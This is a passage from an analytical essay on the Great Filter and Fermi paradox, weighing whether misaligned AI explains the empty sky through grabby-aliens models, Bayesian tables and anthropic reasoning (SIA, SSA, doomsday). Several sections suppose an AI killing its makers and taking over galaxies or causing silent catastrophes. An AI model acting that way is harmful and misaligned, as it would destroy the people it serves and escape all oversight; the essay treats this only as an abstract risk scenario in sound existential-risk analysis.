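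This is a good reply to the claim that AI cannot be the filter, but it does much less to show that AI probably is. Suppose we start by thinking it equally likely that ten other civilizations have existed within reach of us or that none has. Silence is certain if there were none, and has a probability of about 5 percent if there were ten. After seeing the silence, we should think it about 95 percent likely that there were none, and only about 5 percent likely that there were ten and all fell silent. The shared cause is still possible, but a lack of civilizations explains the evidence better.

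The shared cause is also hard to identify. If travel between stars is impossible, that would silence every AI and every biological civilization, whether or not the AIs were misaligned. A shared cause specific to AI might be a flaw that appears in any mind able to rewrite itself, whatever its design or goals. Nobody has shown that such a flaw exists, and the 5 percent is not an estimate based on evidence.

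Deadly probes would be a different kind of shared cause. In this scenario, which David Brin discussed in 1983, stealthy self-replicating machines patrol the galaxy and destroy young civilizations. This could happen without anyone intending it. Centauri Dreams describes how copying errors, building up over long periods, might turn harmless scouts into destroyers. A single population of probes could silence any number of civilizations, so the multiplication above wouldn't apply. Wilman and colleagues report the astronomer Milan Ćirković's view that the scenario fits all the evidence, though it has received remarkably little attention.

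The weak point of the deadly probes explanation is that the probes would have to destroy others without taking much for themselves. Hanson asked why they wouldn't also colonize the systems they visited, since that would give them more probes and leave less for their competitors. If they did colonize, we should see the results. The quiet AI explanation has the same difficulty, although here only one population of probes has to behave strangely.

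### What if we cannot see them coming?

The objection so far depends on an expanding AI being visible. We might not see one that expands very fast, because its machines would arrive soon after its light.

Suppose an expansion began some time ago and has spread at speed v ever since. Its light has filled a sphere, and its colonists have filled a smaller sphere inside that one. We can see the expansion from an uncolonized Earth only if we are in the gap between the two. With c for the speed of light, the gap's share of the larger sphere is

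1 − (v/c)^3.

When something expands at half the speed of light, 87.5 percent of the volume its light has reached is still outside the expansion, so anyone the light has reached will usually have time to see it. That share falls to 27 percent at 90 percent of the speed of light, and to 3 percent at 99 percent. At that speed, almost everywhere the light has reached would already be inside the expansion, where civilizations like ours don't arise, so nearly all the observers who remain would see no sign of it.

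This selection effect plays a central part in the "grabby aliens" model that Hanson and his colleagues set out in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. Grabby civilizations are loud ones that meet four assumptions:

- They all expand at the same speed.
- They clearly change the look of the space they occupy.
- They appear at a rate that rises as a power of time, as it would if evolution had to pass several hard steps, but never inside another grabby civilization's territory.
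- They last until another grabby civilization displaces them.

Nothing here requires them to be biological, so an expanding AI would qualify.

The model has three parameters. For the power, Hanson and his colleagues use six, their middle estimate of the number of hard steps. They estimate the rate at which grabby civilizations appear by treating our own date as a typical one for such a civilization to start. They infer the expansion speed from the fact that we see no grabby civilizations. Slowly expanding ones would usually look much larger in the sky than the full Moon, so they must expand fast, probably at more than half the speed of light. On these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

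The model is meant to explain why we seem to have arrived so early. Many stars will last far longer than the Sun, and the chance of completing several hard steps rises steeply with time, so most civilizations should appear long after today. If grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, a civilization can see an empty sky only if it appears before then.

Hanson and his colleagues infer the high expansion speed from the empty sky, so it is not independent evidence that fast-expanding civilizations exist. They also accept that grabby civilizations might change their territory only subtly. In that case, we could infer little about their speed from our failure to notice them, and astronomers could look for faint circular borders in the sky.

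If the model is roughly right, an AI may have taken over distant galaxies that look untouched to us, because the light we see left them long ago. This weakens the visibility objection for distant galaxies.

It doesn't make expanding AI a filter, though. An AI that takes over a million galaxies has completed every step on Hanson's path, including the last. It can prevent later civilizations from arising in its territory, but that doesn't explain why so few expansions began. The model has only about one expansion for every 10^13 to 3 × 10^15 stars, assuming the average of 100 million stars per galaxy that Hanson and his colleagues use. This is a looser limit than the earlier 10^-22, because most of the expansions begin too late and too far away to have reached us, but it still leaves an enormous filter to explain.

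The speed of expansion alone also cannot explain why Earth is still uncolonized. A reader of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* pointed out that if civilizations were common and expanded at nearly the speed of light, they would have taken most of the available planets long ago, and most civilizations that saw an empty sky would have lived much earlier than we do. The universe would also be unlikely to stay half full by chance. If expansions start at random and a certain number of them would leave half of space empty, about ten times as many would leave only a thousandth of it empty.

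The model also limits q, the chance that a civilization at our stage goes on to expand. For even one other quiet civilization ever to have existed in our galaxy, q would have to be below about one in ten thousand. For one to be active there now, q would have to be below about one in ten million, assuming quiet civilizations last a million years. This limit falls in proportion to their lifespan. If they last only 200 years, as in Garrett's scenario, it is about one in 50 billion, or one in 12 billion if expansions travel at half the speed of light. AI could explain a q that low only if it destroyed or restrained almost every civilization that built it and then almost never spread itself.

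## Does an empty sky raise or lower the risk from AI?

An empty sky lowers the probability of an AI that expands through space, since we would usually be able to see one, but raises the probability of a catastrophe that leaves nothing visible from a distance. How much either probability should change depends mainly on how hard it was for life to reach our stage.

### Four possible histories

Suppose the steps behind us were either very hard (p = 10^-24) or easier (p = 10^-10), and that civilizations at our stage either often expand (q = 0.5) or almost never do (q = 10^-14). All four combinations start out equally likely. We can see N = 10^22 stars, and the whole universe is so much larger that someone like us exists somewhere in all four cases.

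| Past steps | Future | Expected visible expansions (Npq) | Chance of an empty sky | Probability before looking | Probability after looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | Expansion | 0.005 | 99.5% | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Very hard | Silence | 10^-16 | almost 100% | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Easier | Expansion | 5 × 10^11 | almost 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Easier | Silence | 0.01 | 99% | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The empty sky rules out only the combination of an easier past and an expanding future, so the chance of an expanding future falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If the past steps were very hard, we would expect an empty sky whatever civilizations do later, so it would not be evidence about our own future.

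Let h be the probability that the past was very hard and x the probability of an expanding future, both before looking. After looking, the probability of an expanding future is about

hx / (hx + 1 − x).

If we had given the easier past only a 10 percent chance, h would be 0.9 and the probability of the expanding future would fall just from 50 to about 47 percent.

An "expanding future" can be one in which people settle the galaxy with AI's help or one in which an AI kills them and expands on its own. Either would change how the stars look, so the empty sky lowers both probabilities in the same proportion. If misaligned AI were responsible for half of all expansions, the chance of such an AI expanding would fall from 25 to 17 percent, and so would the chance of people expanding with AI's help.

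If AI also caused a tenth of the silent futures, for instance through war, the risk of AI causing a silent future would rise from 5 to 7 percent, and the total risk from AI would fall from 30 to 23 percent. The total falls whenever AI's share of the expanding futures is larger than its share of the silent ones. It probably is, since it is hard to explain why AIs would kill their makers and then nearly always stay silent. This is little comfort, because other kinds of failure become more likely.

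### How uncertain are the early steps?

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that an empty sky should hardly change our view of the future. In their toy example, the chance that a star produces intelligent life is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If we set every factor to its average of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10^-44. But if we let each factor vary over its whole range, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time.

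The uncertainty is much wider than that. Sandberg and his colleagues describe the rate at which life starts with a distribution whose standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude. Before considering evidence from the sky, they find a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Including that evidence raises the first figure to between 53 and 99.6 percent and the second to between 39 and 85 percent. Radio searches of nearby stars add only a few percentage points, while the absence of any settlement of our part of the galaxy has a much larger effect.

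Nearly all of this change falls on the early steps. The median estimate of the fraction of suitable planets with life drops by a factor of 7 to 10^37, depending on the observation. The median lifetime of a detectable civilization falls by at most about half. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct.

This result also depends on what Sandberg and colleagues assume about the future. If we take their 38 percent as a rough value for h but keep even odds on a silent future, the chance of an expanding future falls from 50 to about 28 percent. If we instead start with a 1 percent chance of a silent future, in which practically no civilization ever expands, that chance rises only to 2.6 percent. So the result requires both wide uncertainty about the past and a belief that something is unlikely to stop nearly every civilization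 later. Sandberg and colleagues accept that their conclusion could change if the later factors turned out to be radically uncertain, or if uncertainty about the past shrank to less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding microbes on Mars that arose independently of life on Earth would reduce uncertainty about the past.

### Counting the people in our position

The worked example takes our existence as given. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one's existence is instead evidence for hypotheses on which more observers in one's situation exist. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands tails and two if it lands heads. Under SIA, anyone created should think heads twice as likely as tails.

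Katja Grace applied this rule to the Great Filter in 2010, in an argument often called "SIA doomsday". She imagined three worlds, each with three planets, where life can pass through three stages. In every world, life reaches the last stage on just one planet, and we are at the middle stage. The worlds differ only in where life fails on the other two planets.

| Where the filter lies | Planets reaching the early stage | Planets reaching our stage | Planets reaching the last stage | Probability under SIA |
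|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the early stage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/5 |
| Between the early stage and ours | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/5 |
| After our stage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3/5 |

The three worlds start out equally likely, but the one with the late filter has three times as many planets at our stage as each of the others, so its probability rises from 1/3 to 3/5. With a billion planets instead of three, a late filter would be almost certain.

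In the four-case example, the easier past produces 10^14 times as many civilizations like ours as the very hard past. An easier past is compatible with an empty sky only if the future is silent. SIA therefore reduces the chance of an expanding future from 1/3 to about 10^-14. Starting with only a 10 percent chance of an easier past would raise that only to about 10^-13.

*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of civilizations expanding between galaxies. The model allows the rate at which civilizations like ours appear to vary over many orders of magnitude. SIA then divides the prior probability of each value of q by q, so if q = 0.5 and q = 0.005 seemed equally likely at first, the lower value becomes a hundred times more likely. We also can't assume that the cause of a low q is harmless. If expansion requires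 every civilization to pass several independent tests, such as surviving and then choosing to leave home, SIA makes us more pessimistic about each of them. Even a perfect survey that found no expanding civilizations would not reverse the shift toward lower values of q. Only humanity's own expansion would do that, and by then the estimate would be too late to help us.

An expanding AI is not one of these tests, because a civilization that builds one has got through the filter. Grace concluded that SIA makes both peaceful colonization and an AI takeover of space less likely. A comment under her thesis summary, *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, adds that we should therefore worry less about AI relative to other existential risks. But that doesn't follow if AI could also be a major cause of silent catastrophes. When SIA makes a silent future almost certain, the total risk from AI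 is roughly the fraction of silent futures that AI causes. If AI causes a tenth of them, the risk is about 10 percent.

### Should we trust the rule?

Nick Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" thought experiment shows why many people reject SIA. Physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between two equally plausible theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. It seems absurd that we could learn so much about physics just from existing.

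Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, give the example of a woman who has spent her whole life in a jail cell. Under a rule that behaves much like SIA, she could become 99.9 percent sure that life starts on more than one in a thousand suitable planets. They propose a rule under which she can infer from her existence only that at least one observer was likely to arise somewhere. In the four-case example, at least one observer was likely to arise in every case, so the 10^14-fold advantage of the easier past disappears.

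Olson and Ord say SIA can also be tested. It favors slow expansion, which leaves more room for civilizations like ours to appear. If we thought top speeds of 10 and 90 percent of the speed of light were equally likely, SIA would make us 99.9 percent sure of the lower one. If it turns out that spacecraft can go much faster, that would count against both this prediction and the gloomy one about our survival.

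The best-known rival is the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Under SSA, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, called the reference class. You therefore favor worlds where a larger fraction of those observers are in your position, regardless of how many there are in total. If the reference class contains only people at our stage of development, the answer in the four-case example stays at 1/3.

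If the reference class also includes our descendants, the self-sampling assumption (SSA) leads to the doomsday argument. Brewer and colleagues estimate that about 50 billion humans have been born so far. That would make us extraordinarily early if the eventual total is 10^20, but unremarkable if it is 10^11. SSA therefore raises the odds of the smaller total over the larger by a factor of a billion. For AI, the result depends on whether machines belong in the reference class. If they do, a galaxy full of AIs would make us just as atypical as a galaxy full of people, so SSA counts heavily against an AI takeover of space. If they don't, such a takeover keeps the number of observers in the class small, and Grace notes that we should then strongly expect it.

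In her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), Grace compared SIA, SSA and a third rule, and found that they mostly imply a higher risk of extinction than we would otherwise think, although SSA gives different results with some parameters. She argues that we can therefore raise our estimate without settling which rule is right. Her argument is reasonable for extinction in general, but much less so for AI, where SSA alone can either raise or lower the estimate.

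*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, a post by Xu based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, raises an objection that applies even if we accept SIA. An expanding civilization could run simulations of its past, and these might contain far more people who see what we see than all the unsimulated planets do. If expansion produced a trillion times as many such people as the silent alternative, SIA would favor expansion by a trillion to one. We could then infer from SIA that we are probably in a simulation run by a civilization that did expand, but we would learn little about where the filter lies for unsimulated civilizations.

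This doesn't improve our own prospects much. Simulating a civilization that spreads across a galaxy would probably take much more computing power than simulating one planet, so whoever runs the simulation might stop it before we got that far. If we assume we are not simulated, the original argument for a late filter applies again. But anyone who trusts SIA enough to believe the figure of 10^-14 also has to take the simulation argument seriously. Neither Xu nor Shulman endorses SIA as a way of making decisions.

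### If AI is easy to build

In 2014, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that either the filter is early or AI is hard. A civilization with advanced AI could easily colonize the universe, so whatever stops nearly all civilizations must do so before they develop it. If AI is easy, we are already close to having it, and nearly all of the filter must be behind us.

For the second option to explain the silence, AI would have to be so hard that almost no civilization ever builds it. Even a delay of a thousand years would make no difference unless something else destroyed the civilization first. Progress up to late 2026 makes this option look weak. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that professional-standard forecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than actually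 occurred. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, largely because of AI itself. They forecast that AI will probably overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

An AI that does research better than people still cannot build starships without factories, so a disaster could stop a civilization before it expands into space. To explain the empty sky, such a disaster would have to stop nearly every civilization in what may be a short interval, even though civilizations presumably develop technologies in different orders. A war fought with AI is a better candidate than an unrelated disaster because it would come during that interval everywhere. Without such a disaster, if AI is easy to build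 and can expand, the filter is probably early. An early filter makes both a good future in space and an expanding AI more plausible.

A late filter and an expanding AI cannot both await us. Miller (2018) argues from this, in *When two existential risks are better than one*, that convincing evidence for both dangers should possibly make us more optimistic than convincing evidence for only one.

For example, suppose the two dangers can't both be real and each has a 10 percent chance of being real, so there is an 80 percent chance that neither is. Suppose also that our methods of assessing them are 90 percent likely to be perfectly reliable, and otherwise no better than tossing a coin for each danger. If the methods indicate only one danger, the chance that we face neither falls to about 17 percent. If they indicate both, they must be unreliable, and the chance returns to 80 percent.

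The optimism depends on the two warnings sharing a source of error. If they instead go wrong independently, and each is ten times as likely when its danger is real, the chance that we face neither danger is 42 percent after one warning and 29 percent after two. The evidence that AI is advancing quickly and the evidence that life starts easily come from very different fields, so there is little reason to expect them to share a source of error.

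### Does a late filter call for more caution?

Hanson argues that the more of the filter lies ahead, the more carefully we should avoid disasters. In *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012), Shulman gives a reason to doubt that such care would work. He recalls the story of a man who meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death had always planned to find him. If almost every civilization fails, almost none adopts a plan that works. So if we adopt a plan, that is strong evidence that it will fail, unless hardly any other civilizations would have tried it.

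If q is 10^-14 and one civilization in a thousand tries some precaution, that precaution can succeed at most once in 10^11 attempts. For it to work half the time, no more than about one civilization in 50 trillion could have tried it. Knowing about the Great Filter is surely more common than that.

Shulman grants that a precaution might improve our chances even if we remained almost certain to fail. But doubling a chance of 10^-14 achieves almost nothing. Precautions can do far more good if the past steps were very hard and civilizations at our stage often expand. In that case, there were probably no earlier civilizations within sight of us that could have tried to control AI, so the empty sky is no evidence that we would fail.
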